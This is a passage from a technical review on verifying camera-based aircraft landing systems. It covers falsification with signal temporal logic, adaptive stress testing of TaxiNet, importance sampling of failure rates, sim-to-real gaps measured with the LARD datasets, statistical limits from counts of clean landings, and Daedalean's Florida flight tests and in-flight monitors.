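Li and colleagues acknowledge that their sensor model does not capture the state-dependent errors of learned perception or the effects of light and weather. They plan to add perception contracts to Verse. The tube would then have to cover every flight the contract allows, including any kind that the ten simulated flights missed.

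## Searching the simulator for failed landings

Falsification is a directed search for a simulated flight that violates a stated requirement. One such flight shows that the simulated system is unsafe, but failing to find one does not prove that the system is safe.

A search can miss a violation that exists. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), whose experiments don't involve landing, used requirements for which simulated annealing, a common search method, had found violations in 55% to 90% of its runs. A single run would therefore have missed them 10% to 45% of the time.

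### Turning a requirement into a score

To get closer to a failure, the search must rank successful flights by how close they came to failing. Engineers therefore write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Its rules give each flight a score that is positive if the flight meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. This score is usually called robustness, which is different from a network's robustness to changed pixels.

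For the requirement "the lateral offset always stays below 20 m", the score is the smallest margin at any time in the flight:

ρ = min over t of (20 − |y(t)|)

The table works this out for two short flights.

| Time | Flight A: offset | Flight A: margin | Flight B: offset | Flight B: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 12 m | 8 m | 12 m | 8 m |
| 5 s | 16 m | 4 m | 18 m | 2 m |
| 10 s | 17 m | 3 m | 21 m | −1 m |
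| 15 s | 9 m | 11 m | 11 m | 9 m |
| 20 s | 1 m | 19 m | 3 m | 17 m |
| Score | | 3 m | | −1 m |

Flight A passes with 3 m to spare. Flight B violates the requirement by 1 m, although it ends close to the centreline. If flight A had a crosswind of 5 m/s and a flight in calmer wind passed with 7 m to spare, the search would test a stronger wind next and might find flight B.

"Always" takes the lowest margin, "eventually" takes the highest, and "and" takes the lower of two scores. For "the offset eventually falls below 2 m", flight A scores 1 m and flight B scores −1 m.

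*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that the score generally doesn't vary smoothly and can have several separate low points. Standard tools such as Breach and S-TaLiRo therefore use trial-and-error methods that don't need to calculate a slope. Learned vision can make the search harder. If a network switches to a parallel runway only at one sun angle, the scores at all other angles may be safely high and do nothing to guide the search toward that one.

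### A landing system for small airports

Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues searched for failures in a camera-based landing system meant for airports without expensive landing equipment (*Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, 2021). They used X-Plane to simulate a Beechcraft Baron 58 approaching Ann Arbor's runway 06 and ran the controller in the engineering program Simulink.

The only learned part of the system is a YOLO network, retrained on 450 simulated images, that draws a box around the runway. The software matches the boxed area to reference images, taken along the ideal approach path, in which people had marked the runway's corners. It then computes the aircraft's pose from the corners, using the barometer to help determine height. A conventional controller follows a 3° glide path.

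The requirements cover the final approach down to a height of 5 m, which leaves out the touchdown.

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Forward speed | From 2.6 m/s below to 5.1 m/s above 1.3 times the stall speed |
| Sideways speed | 1.5 m/s either way |
| Descent rate | No climbing, and at most twice the normal rate for a 3° path |
| Lateral offset | 2° either side of the centreline, measured from a point 3,048 m past the runway threshold |
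| Height | Within 0.7° of the glide path, plus an allowance for where the aircraft touches down |

An aircraft can cross the threshold 106 m to one side and still meet the lateral limit. The limit on sideways speed is much stricter. At 50 m/s, flying 1.7° away from the runway's direction is enough to break it. Shoouri and colleagues also checked two real flights, by a regional jet and a Cessna 172, and both violated the forward-speed limit. They suggest that sensor noise may be responsible and point out that the limits are rough estimates. An aircraft can therefore violate the limits without crashing, or meet them without reaching the runway.

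Combining the five limits into one score is also a problem because the margins have different units. The sideways-speed margin cannot exceed 1.5, while the lateral-offset margin is about 134 for an aircraft on the centreline 800 m out. Shoouri and colleagues don't mention rescaling the margins. Without rescaling, the lowest margin will nearly always be a speed, so the score won't reflect an aircraft's lateral offset until the offset has almost reached its limit.

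### What the landing search found

In the first test, the controller received the true state, and Breach added noise to one quantity at a time. Shoouri and colleagues raised the noise limit until Breach found a violation. The controller tolerated errors of up to 6.5 m in lateral offset, 2° in roll and 16% in height. The vision system's average errors during a simulated landing were much smaller, at 0.28 m in lateral offset and under 0.1° in roll. With the vision system in the loop, an approach that began on the glide path met all five requirements.

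Those tolerances are weakly supported, because Breach tried only five noise samples at each level. If the samples were random, five passes would rule out with 95% confidence only failure rates above 45%. Shoouri and colleagues don't name the optimisation method used to choose the samples. A real estimate also contains errors in every quantity at once.

The second test used a 21-by-21 grid of starting offsets, up to 10 m to either side of the glide path and up to 10 m above or below it. The aircraft flew parallel to the glide path until it was 800 m from the runway, then tried to rejoin the path. The table gives the approximate offsets at that distance for which the approach met the requirements.

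| Source of the pose | Lateral offset | Height offset |
|---|---|---|
| True state from X-Plane | −6 to 7 m | −9 to 8 m |
| Vision system | −4 to 6 m | −7 to 6 m |

Using the vision system shrank the passing area by about 40%. Large lateral offsets tended to make the aircraft exceed the sideways-speed limit, and large height offsets tended to make it exceed the descent-rate limit, so many of these failures were corrections too abrupt to meet the requirements. A more serious failure occurred when the aircraft swung so severely that the runway left the camera's view and the vision system stopped giving reasonable estimates. Testing the network on images from normal approaches would not reveal this failure, because it depends on the aircraft's movement.

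Shoouri and colleagues flew every approach without wind and describe no tests in different light.

### A taxiing network that failed in shadow

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) included light and weather among their search variables in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. They studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the runway on the ground, so their results don't measure how well any system lands.

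The tests varied the aircraft's position along and across the runway, its heading, the type of cloud, the rain and the time of day. In each 30-second run, the aircraft had to get within 1.5 m of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there. Failures were so common that random sampling was enough to find them. In more than 4,000 runs, TaxiNet met the requirement 55% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time.

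Boeing had not told the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they had to infer the gaps in the training data from the failures. Plotting the score against each variable showed poor performance in the early morning, when the light was dim, and at an intersection with another runway, where the painted markings disappeared. Performance was also erratic on clear afternoons. Fremont and colleagues suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which moves across the image after noon. They repeated the runs with shadows switched off in X-Plane, and the fluctuations disappeared.

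They also reran the failed cases with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. Every run then passed, so the failures came from the network and not the steering controller.

Fremont and colleagues then retrained the network on new images from a wide range of conditions.

| Version | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
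| Retrained on random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images near the intersection and runway start | 86% | 0.5% |

The training sets were the same size as the original, so the gain came from more suitable images rather than a larger number. Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud. Even the last version still typically strayed several metres at the intersection, and it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. In a separate experiment, adding only intersection images to an existing training set lowered the pass rate from 82% to 73%.

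Fremont and colleagues consider a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system. The training images and test runs also came from similar conditions on one runway, so the improvement may not hold at other airports.

### Looking for the most likely failure

Random simulation runs are less effective at finding failures when failures are rare. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that causes a failure. It uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards. The search receives a penalty for unlikely disturbances and a much larger one for runs that end safely.

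In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) applied the method to a Cessna 208B taxiing in the X-Plane simulator. At each step, a network checker found the pixel changes that would shift the rudder command most, within a set limit, so the search only had to choose the size and direction of the disturbance. With two choices per step, the search found no failure when pixels could change by up to 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.028, about seven grey levels of an 8-bit camera, it found disturbances that drove the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps.

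With disturbances of size 0.035, the successful sequence turned the aircraft right and then sharply left, so that it crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. The same strategy failed to push the aircraft off when it started elsewhere and didn't cross in a gap. Random disturbances of the same size never moved it more than 5 m from the centreline.

Which failure is most likely depends on the assumed probabilities. Julian and colleagues treat the disturbances at different steps as independent, so 26 disturbed images count as 26 separate events. A smudge on the lens could disturb all 26, which would make a long sequence of disturbances far more likely than its score indicates.

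### From one failure to a failure rate

Finding a failure doesn't show how often failures happen. The direct way to estimate the rate is to simulate flights under realistic conditions and count, but a failure rate of one in a billion would take billions of flights. Importance sampling simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then corrects for it. If p(τ) is the probability of flight τ in operation and q(τ) is its probability in the test, the estimate from N flights is

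p̂ = (1/N) × the sum of p(τ)/q(τ) over the flights that failed

Suppose severe glare affects one landing in 1,000, but a tester includes it in half of 1,000 simulated landings. Each glare landing then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 400 landings fail, all of them in glare, the estimated failure rate is 400 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.08%. Simulating 1,000 landings with glare at its usual rate would produce fewer than one failure on average.

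Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, estimated how often a neural runway detector misses the runway in X-Plane images. They varied only the distance to the runway and the angle of the glide path. Their program fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next images, favouring uncertain areas, the edges of failure regions and likely failures. The detector failed on 571 of the 999 images chosen this way. After weighting the results by how often each distance and angle should occur, they estimated a failure rate of 0.58%, at which ordinary sampling would have found about six failures in 999 images.

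Moss and colleagues stress that this figure depends heavily on the assumed distances and angles. It is also a rate per image, which, as with perception contracts, doesn't determine the rate per landing, and a missed detection may not cause a failed landing.

An estimate can also be too low because the search concentrates on one kind of failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reports a pendulum test in which an older method sampled falls to only one side and underestimated the failure rate by about half. The paper's own method adapts the disturbances to the system's current state. Across four systems, its average error was 6% to 18% of the true rate, compared with 28% to 81% for ordinary sampling with the same number of runs. One of the four systems prevents an F-16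 from hitting the ground, but none lands an aircraft using a camera.

In newer work on road vehicles, searches still tend to settle on a few kinds of failure. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that adaptive stress testing and a related method can find rare failures of commercial driving software, but leaves this problem to future work.

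### Removing failures from the verified conditions

Removing only the starting state of a failed flight would leave nearby states that probably lead to failure too. Engineers need to simulate more flights from those states to find how far the failures extend, then exclude the whole region with a margin. They can then attempt a reachability proof for the remaining set.

For Shoouri and colleagues' vision system, the candidate set at 800 m would be a box from −4 to 6 m sideways and −7 to 6 m vertically. The box should be somewhat smaller in practice, because passing and failing starts are mixed near its edges, and no sound method can prove the requirement for a set that contains a failing start. The sweep didn't test the starts between grid points, so the reachable set still has to cover them.

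At the same distance, the 3° limit in Bougacha and colleagues' operational design domain allows 42 m to either side. To use this landing system, an operator would have to declare a much narrower domain or allow faster sideways corrections. Faster corrections seem reasonable at 800 m, because the aircraft still has time to settle on the centreline.

Excluding conditions such as light takes more care, because the variable in the search may not be the cause of the failure. Excluding clear afternoons would have kept the aircraft's shadow out of TaxiNet's images on the tested runway, but on a runway facing another way the shadow could appear in the morning. The exclusion should therefore be defined by the sun's direction relative to the aircraft. Fremont and colleagues could justify this only because they had tested the shadow separately. Excluding the intersection would mean keeping the aircraft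 off that part of the runway, so retraining is more practical.

After each exclusion, the search has to run again on the smaller set, since the first search may have used most of its flights on the failures just removed. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes using importance sampling to estimate the probability of failure that remains within a candidate starting set, with a statistical limit on the estimate's error. For a landing system, this estimate would also require a realistic model of how often each starting state occurs.

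## What simulated landings cannot establish

A reachability proof and a run of successful simulated landings both apply to a simulated aircraft, and neither is guaranteed to hold in flight. The simulator may draw the runway or move the aircraft differently from the real world (the sim-to-real gap). A real flight may involve weather, light or an airport that the simulations did not include. A system with rare failures may also complete a few hundred simulated landings by luck, which is the only one of these problems that more computing time helps with.

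### Real footage in LARD

Researchers have measured the gap for runway detectors by training them on synthetic images and testing them on photographs. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) provides a dataset for this. Its training set has 14,433 images of 32 runways at 16 airports, all from Google Earth Studio, which builds views from satellite photographs. The test set has 2,221 synthetic images from 40 other airports and 103 frames from videos of real landings, usually filmed in the cockpit. A later release has more than 1,800 real frames.

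The operational design domain is a cone of approach positions, from about 5.6 km to 150 m before the aiming point, which is 300 m past the runway threshold. The aircraft may be up to 4° to either side, on a descent path between 2.2° and 3.8°, with its nose between level and 8° down. Roll and heading may each vary by 10° either way. The main task also requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway and standard threshold stripes.

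*YOLO-RWY* (2024) compares a small standard detector, YOLOv8n, with a modified version, both trained only on LARD's synthetic images. A detection counts as correct if the area its box shares with the true box, divided by the area the two boxes cover together, meets a threshold. The score, average precision, rewards finding runways and penalises false detections. It is averaged over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and a perfect detector scores 1. The difficult real footage is a hand-picked set that includes cloud, bad weather and awkward light.

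| Detector and input image size | Synthetic | Real, ordinary | Real, difficult | All real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n, 640 pixels | 0.754 | 0.586 | 0.348 | 0.545 |
| Modified, 640 pixels | 0.760 | 0.611 | 0.413 | 0.578 |
| Modified, tested at 1,280 pixels | 0.785 | 0.744 | 0.517 | 0.707 |
| Modified, trained and tested at 1,280 pixels | 0.848 | 0.750 | 0.489 | 0.709 |

Every detector did worse on real footage, but the simulator's appearance explains only part of the drop. Testing the same modified detector on larger images cut the difference between synthetic and real scores from 0.18 to 0.08, so shrinking the images caused much of the original gap.

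Distance probably explains some of the rest. At 70 m/s, an aircraft 80 s from landing is 5.6 km away, about the far limit of the synthetic images. Some real frames come from 80 to 160 s before landing, a range the training set hardly covers. On the ordinary footage from that range, the modified detector scored 7.8 times as high as YOLOv8n, so YOLOv8n scored at most 0.13 there.

The comparison also shows that synthetic and real scores can move in opposite directions. Among the network designs for combining image features, the one that raised the synthetic score most lowered the score on every real test set. Adding blur, weather effects and other distortions to the training images lowered the synthetic score from 0.754 to 0.749 but raised the overall real score from 0.545 to 0.563. A team with only synthetic test images would have made the wrong choice both times. The real scores are probably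 slightly too high, though, because the researchers used the same real footage to decide how often to apply the distortions.

These scores don't convert into metres of pose error. In the earlier pinhole example, a runway 1,000 m away is 40 pixels wide. A correctly sized box placed 10 pixels too far to the right has an overlap of 0.6 and passes three of the ten thresholds. Used directly, that box would put the runway 10 m too far to the right, but the next stage of the pipeline detects the runway corners inside the box and might correct the error.

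LARD's real frames also cannot be used to measure the gap in pose estimation, because the videos don't record where the aircraft was. Measuring it requires photographs taken from an aircraft while another instrument measures its position. Flight tests such as those in Daedalean's *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021) can supply them.

### Five image sources in LARD 2.0

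LARD 2.0 uses five image sources instead of one: Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS, Bing Maps, X-Plane and Flight Simulator. Bougacha and colleagues rendered about 110,000 images of 260 busy airports and split the airports roughly evenly between training and testing, so no test runway appears in training.

The new domain is narrower from side to side than the original but broader in other ways. It includes descent paths from 1.8° to 5.2° and headings up to 24° off the runway's direction at long range. Roll can reach 30° in the outermost segment and 10° in the last 2.5 km. The domain still excludes bad weather, partly because some of the five sources cannot render it.

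A YOLOv8 detector trained on runways inside the domain scored 0.697 on runways of that kind, or 0.967 when an overlap of 0.5 counted as a match. It also found 57% of the runways just outside the domain. Adding those runways to the training data raised that share to 95% but lowered the score inside the domain from 0.697 to 0.627, because the scoring treats detections outside the domain as false. All the test images are synthetic, so none of these figures measures performance on real footage.

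LARD 2.0 measures the gap between one simulator and another. Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven YOLOv11 detectors, one on each of five sources, one on each combination of four, and one on all five. The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and badly on the others. Google Earth was the best single source, and training on all five gave the best average. Training on varied sources should also help with real images if they differ from simulated images in roughly the ways the simulators differ from each other, but this similarity is an assumption.

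### Why realistic pictures are not enough

Bougacha and colleagues describe recent flight simulators as "almost photorealistic", yet X-Plane transferred worst to the other sources. That result doesn't establish how well X-Plane transfers to photographs. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on 10,000 daytime images from X-Plane 12 and tested it on 200 real photographs. It scored 59.0 out of 100, against 58.6 for the same design trained on 1,000 real photographs. The synthetic set covered ten times as many airports, which may have made up for less realistic textures. The network had also been pretrained on ordinary photographs in both cases.

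People judge a simulated image's realism by eye, but the landing depends on the network's output for that image. Julian and colleagues showed in taxiing tests that pixel changes a person might barely notice can be enough to cause a failure. Conversely, some developers deliberately train on unrealistic images, with random textures and lighting, in the hope that the network will process a real photograph as one more variation.

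A direct test would take a real photograph with a known pose, render the same pose in the simulator and run the network on both:

difference = F(real image) − F(simulated image)

where F is the network's pose estimate. Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline and the network places it 5 m to the right in both images. The network is wrong, but the simulator has reproduced its error, so a simulated landing would show the consequences. If the network is exact on the simulated image and 5 m off on the photograph, the simulated landing hides the problem, however good the picture looks. One matching pair proves little, so the test needs many pairs from across the operational design domain.

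### Weather outside the proof

Suppose engineers established the 3 m error limit of the lateral-offset example in clear daylight, and the aircraft now lands at night. If the error at night is at most 2 m, the bound after 20 steps is 4.2 m instead of 5.1 m. If the error can reach 25 m, the bound is 24.4 m, past the edge of a 40 m runway. The daytime calculation is correct and the same in both cases, so it cannot show which error limit holds at night.

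Large changes of this kind do happen. Chigot and colleagues trained a detector only on real daytime photographs, and its score fell from 58.6 to 15.2 on night photographs of the same eight airports. No simulator was involved, so the drop was not a sim-to-real gap.

Statistical guarantees have the same limit. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) uses sample images to choose how much to enlarge a detector's boxes so that they contain the runway at a chosen rate. That rate is guaranteed for new images only if they come from the same mix as the samples. The study's test set has 2,315 LARD images. Going by the published counts for a set of that size, about 4% of them are real. With that mix, the boxes could contain the runway in 95% of images even if they missed it in every real one.

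Declaring an operational design domain is an honest way to address this limitation, provided that the aircraft stays inside the domain. The declaration must list every condition that affects the network. For example, specifying "good weather" does not exclude the glare that made Li and colleagues' keypoint network fail, because glare occurs under clear skies.

### How many clean landings a claim needs

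Now suppose that the simulator is perfect and the simulated conditions match real operations. Let p be the probability that a landing fails. If landings are independent, the probability that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

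p ≈ 3/n

| Clean landings | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% (from the exact formula) |
| 1,000 | One in 334 |
| 1,000,000 | One in 334,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | One in a billion |

Bansal and colleagues' ten flights per scenario belong in the top row, if all ten landed safely.

For large airliners, the customary target is that a system should fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. If every flight lasts an hour and a failed landing is catastrophic, that allows about one failed landing in a billion. After a million simulated landings without a failure, the statistical upper limit on the failure rate is still 3,000 times too high. Lowering it to the target would take 3 billion landings without a failure. At 100 seconds each, these would take one computer about 9,500 years in real time, or 10,000 computers about a year.

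A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If engineers then change the network, the count should restart, because the earlier landings tested a different system. Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs, but only if engineers know how often each dangerous condition occurs.

It is easier to simulate many landings than to make them independent. If something about an airport causes the detector to make errors, a thousand approaches to that airport will probably all fail, and approaches to other airports won't reveal the problem. The sample size for that kind of fault is the number of airports. Even if the 40 airports in LARD's synthetic test set were a random selection, success at all of them would rule out only faults that affect more than about 7% of airports.

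Untested conditions put a floor under the limit. If a share s of real landings happens in conditions that nobody simulated, all of those landings could fail, and the limit on the overall failure rate becomes

(1 − s) × 3/n + s

With s = 1%, a million clean landings give a limit of just over 1%, and a billion would barely change it.

### Adding a measured gap to the reachable set

Real trials can measure a simulator's error, and a verifier can then allow for that much error at every step. For this to work, the trials must match the simulated conditions, including the type of aircraft. Shoouri and colleagues' simulated approach met all five landing requirements and their two real flights did not, but the real flights used different types of aircraft, so the difference in results doesn't measure the simulator's error.

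Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, made a like-for-like comparison with ground robots. They sent a robot to a random position, gave it a random command and measured its state one time step later. They compared that state with the prediction of a simple model given the same start and command. After N repetitions, they took the largest difference as the measured gap, Λ. The set of possible next states is then

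R(x, u) = { f(x, u) + d : ‖d‖ ≤ Λ }

where f is the model, x is the state, u is the command and d is any disturbance no larger than Λ. The statistics are the same as for clean landings. With 600 samples, there is 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of further differences exceed Λ, and with 100 samples the figure is 3%. Only one number is fitted, so the bound doesn't need the correction that DryVR's needed.

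Akella and colleagues tuned one controller in simulation for small wheeled robots, using 600 samples, and another for a four-legged robot, using 100. They tuned each until they had 95% confidence that it would succeed in at least 99% of random scenarios. They then ran the controllers on the real robots without further tuning. The wheeled robots succeeded in all 40 reported tests and the four-legged robot in all 10. These results agree with the simulations, but by themselves they rule out only failure rates above 7% for the wheeled robots and 26% for the four-legged robot.

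The gap for the wheeled robots was 0.198, apparently measured as a distance that combines metres and radians. At the published top speed, a robot moves less than 7 mm per step. If a worst-case reachable set grew by almost 20 cm per step, it would extend across the 3.2 m arena in about half a second and could not be used to prove that the robot avoids anything.

Akella and colleagues could still verify the controller because they drew each disturbance at random instead of assuming the worst case. Random disturbances largely cancel out, but a real difference between simulation and flight, such as a misplaced runway or an unmodelled crosswind, may push the aircraft the same way every time. In the lateral-offset example, the steady half-metre crosswind added 5 m to the long-run bound, whereas independent random pushes of up to half a metre either way typically move the aircraft by only about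 0.7 m. A landing proof should therefore use the worst case unless flight data show that the errors are independent.

One way to keep the worst case from becoming too wide is to let the gap vary. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) replaces the single number with a function γ of the state and command:

x(k+1) ∈ f(x(k), u(k)) + [−γ(x(k), u(k)), γ(x(k), u(k))]

For a landing, the gap γ could be small at altitude and larger near the ground, where the model's estimate of lift may be wrong. Including the gap reduced the set of states within which the controller could be guaranteed to keep the system. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) develops a version of the method for simulators with random behaviour, and its guarantee is probabilistic. Despite their titles, both papers define the gap as the difference between simple equations and a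 detailed simulator. A guarantee for the aircraft would also have to account for a second gap, between the detailed simulator and real flights.

The real data must also include the camera. Akella and colleagues read the robots' states directly, so their gap covers movement but not perception. A landing team would have to record the true pose, the camera image, the command and the next pose, then measure separately how far the simulator is off in the network's estimate and in the aircraft's movement. Suppose that flights show the estimate to be up to 1 m worse than in simulation, and the movement to be off by up to 0.2 m per step. The lateral-offset bound becomes

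r(k+1) = 0.9 r(k) + 0.4 + 0.2, with r(0) = 20

After 20 steps, the aircraft could be 7.7 m from the runway centreline instead of 5.1 m. A wheel 5 m from the middle of the aircraft would still be 7.3 m inside the runway edge, so the landing proof still holds.

The resulting guarantee covers only landings drawn from the same conditions as the flights that supplied the data. If those flights all took place on clear mornings at one airport, the margins apply only to clear mornings there. As with perception contracts, a limit that holds for 99.5% of time steps needn't hold throughout 99.5% of landings, so each sample should be the largest gap in a whole landing. About 300 real landings would then support a claim that the limit holds throughout 99% of landings, and a claim that it fails in at most one landing in a billion would require about 3 billion.

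### Cases that flight tests cannot reach

Simulation is most useful for conditions that are too rare or dangerous to fly in deliberately. Chigot and colleagues' night results show that synthetic images can improve performance on real images in a condition missing from the real training data. They replaced half of their 10,000 synthetic images with night scenes and trained several detectors without any real night photographs.

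| Training images | Score on real day photographs | Score on real night photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Real, day only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic, day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Real and synthetic, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Real and synthetic, with training to represent both alike | 67.5 | 43.8 |

The synthetic images nearly tripled the night score, though it stayed well below the daytime one. Some of the gain may have come from the larger number of airports rather than the night scenes. Night scores for detectors trained on synthetic daytime images alone would separate the two effects, but Chigot and colleagues don't report them.

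A simulator also allows experiments that no flight test can perform. Fremont and colleagues, for example, switched off the aircraft's shadow. A simulated crash is useful even if the simulator is imperfect, because engineers learn what to look for in real images or in a safer flight at altitude.

Real images can improve a detector in ways that more simulated images may not. In *YOLO-RWY*, further training on synthetic images similar to the original ones made the detector worse on every test set. Further training that included ordinary real footage raised its score on difficult real footage from 0.413 to as much as 0.579, although none of the difficult footage was used in training.

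## Flight tests, in-flight monitors and regulatory approval

Developers usually take a landing system from simulation to flight in stages, replacing the simulated parts of the closed loop with real ones. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the landing software runs on the aircraft's computer while a simulator supplies the sensor readings and responds to the software's commands. Developers then fly the system outdoors on a small aircraft before flying approaches in a full-size one.

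| Stage | What it adds to simulation | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Real processing times, computing load and data links | Real light, weather and airflow |
| Small outdoor aircraft | Real images and wind, with the system steering | The range, speed and weight of the full-size aircraft |
| Full-size approaches | Real runways at the true range and speed | Rare conditions, and failures too dangerous to provoke |

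A hardware run bypasses the camera if the simulator sends images directly to the computer. Displaying the images on a screen in front of the camera includes the lens and sensor in the test, but a screen cannot reproduce the sun's brightness.

Losing a small aircraft costs little, so engineers can test one by covering part of its camera lens or giving it a false pad position. The real MiniHawk would suit such tests, but its short descents to a pad would reveal little about a runway approach, which starts kilometres away.

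### Eighteen approaches in Florida

On 31 March 2021, the Swiss company Daedalean demonstrated a learned landing system to FAA researchers in a Cessna 182. One network finds the runway in a 12.3-megapixel image. Another takes a small crop around the runway and outputs six numbers that describe its outline, such as the point where its edges would meet. A fixed formula computes a pose from these numbers and the runway's width, which comes from a database. Daedalean chose not to rely on the runway's four corners, because trees can hide them and a small error in one can cause a large error in height.

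A pilot flew the aircraft while the system displayed its guidance, so the flights tested the pose estimates but not the closed loop. A bad estimate could not steer the aircraft to a place where the next estimate would be worse.

Daedalean counts eighteen approaches on two flights, which matches its account if the two final landings at the home airport are left out.

| Runway | Approaches | Earlier approaches used for training | Result |
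|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 4 | 25 | Good guidance, but two approaches with hard turns lost the runway for a few seconds |
| Vero Beach 12L | 4 | 0 | Good guidance on two, none on the other two |
| Vero Beach 12R | 3 | 0 | Good guidance despite severe glare |
| Sebastian 23 | 7 | 2 | Guidance began 2.6 km out at first, and later as the light faded |

On the first approach, the system's guidance stayed within 0.3° of the GPS track most of the way. Daedalean measures height angles from a point 1,000 m past the runway threshold and sideways angles from 2,000 m past it. An error of 0.3° is about 8 m in height and 13 m sideways at the near end of the tested range, 556 m before the threshold. At the far end, 3.7 km out, it is about 25 m in height and 30 m sideways. The GPS track was uncertain by about 10 m, so these flights could not confirm an error limit as small as the 3 m in the lateral-offset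 example. Confirming that limit would require a more precise reference, such as satellite navigation corrected by a ground station.

The two brief losses happened because the onboard computer could run the runway detector only once every 1.4 seconds. In a turn of 10° per second, the view rotates 14° in that time. A hardware-in-the-loop run with simulated hard turns could have revealed this on the ground.

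On the two failed approaches, a parallel runway came into view first. The system's uncertainty became very high, so it gave no guidance, which is much safer than guiding the pilot to the wrong runway. Between airports, it also briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway.

On one approach to Vero Beach 12R, the system slightly underestimated both distance and height because the runway width in the database was wrong. If the stored width is 5% too small, the estimated distance and height are also 5% too small, but the glide angle is still correct. A proof that treats the stored width as exact would not cover this error, however well the network performs.

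The FAA pilots reported that in the evening the system failed to detect a runway they could see. The camera had a fixed aperture and a maximum exposure of 5 ms, so its images were darker than the pilots' view. The final landing in low light, when the system found no runway, was well outside the declared operating conditions, which require the sun to be at least 5° above the horizon.

The system gave guidance down to touchdown, but Daedalean evaluated it only up to a point 556 m before the runway threshold. Eighteen approaches in one day are also too few to establish a low failure rate.

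AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) describes later closed-loop flights in which Daedalean's system, connected to a Moog flight computer, navigated a Bell OH-58 helicopter without GPS. The campaign also tested landing guidance.

### Checking the proof's assumptions in flight

A reachability proof applies to a flight only while the proof's assumptions hold. An in-flight monitor can check some of these assumptions directly, such as whether the aircraft began its approach inside the verified starting set. It cannot directly check whether the estimator's error stays within the assumed limit, because that would require knowing the aircraft's true pose.

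The monitor can still check a consequence of the limit on estimation error. In the lateral-offset example, the true offset after 20 steps is at most 5.1 m and the estimate is wrong by at most 3 m, so the measured offset should be no more than 8.1 m. A reading of 12 m would show that an assumption has failed, perhaps because of wind or a bad image. However, a low reading doesn't show that the assumptions hold, since the monitor would also read 2 m if the true offset were 25 m and the estimate were wrong by 23 m.

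Daedalean designed several monitors to detect unfamiliar conditions. One uses a rough position from other sensors to check that the aircraft is in the region where the system should work. Another compares the image's brightness, contrast and sharpness with the expected ranges. A third runs four copies of the runway network, trained from different random starting weights, and raises an alarm if their combined uncertainty is too high. This uncertainty includes each copy's estimate of its own error and the disagreement between copies.

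Daedalean warns that the copies must not fail in the same ways. Copies with the same design and training data could easily all make the same mistake in glare. The monitors for unfamiliar inputs were unfinished in March 2021 and switched off during the flights, so the flights don't show whether the monitors would have rejected the river.

### Uncertainty for each runway corner

Valentin and colleagues combine predicted uncertainty with a geometric check on each image. Their network takes a 224 by 224 pixel crop and produces a coarse heatmap for each of the runway's four corners. It converts each heatmap into probabilities and averages the cell positions, weighted by probability. For example, if columns 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the corner's horizontal position is 1.2. The average can fall between cells, so the network can locate corners more finely than the heatmap's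 grid spacing.

The network also predicts a standard deviation σ for each coordinate. For a coordinate with error e, the usual training penalty is

e² / (2σ²) + ln σ

The first term penalises a large error with a small predicted σ, and the second discourages the network from always predicting a large σ. The average penalty is lowest when σ matches the typical size of the errors. The published formula gives the second term twice the weight needed for this match, which would make the predicted σ about 29% too small. The network's σ values were indeed somewhat too small, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use.

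The average corner error was 0.50 to 0.80 pixels, depending on the network design, compared with 1.46 to 10.59 pixels for the same designs with a conventional output layer. The networks ran 30 to 60 times a second on a consumer laptop. Valentin and colleagues split LARD's training images at random into training and validation sets. Those images show only 32 runways, so the same ones almost certainly appear in both sets. All the images also come from Google Earth Studio, so the good match between predicted and actual errors is untested on new runways and real photographs. Valentin and colleagues call for further tests on real images.

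### A consistency test from satellite navigation

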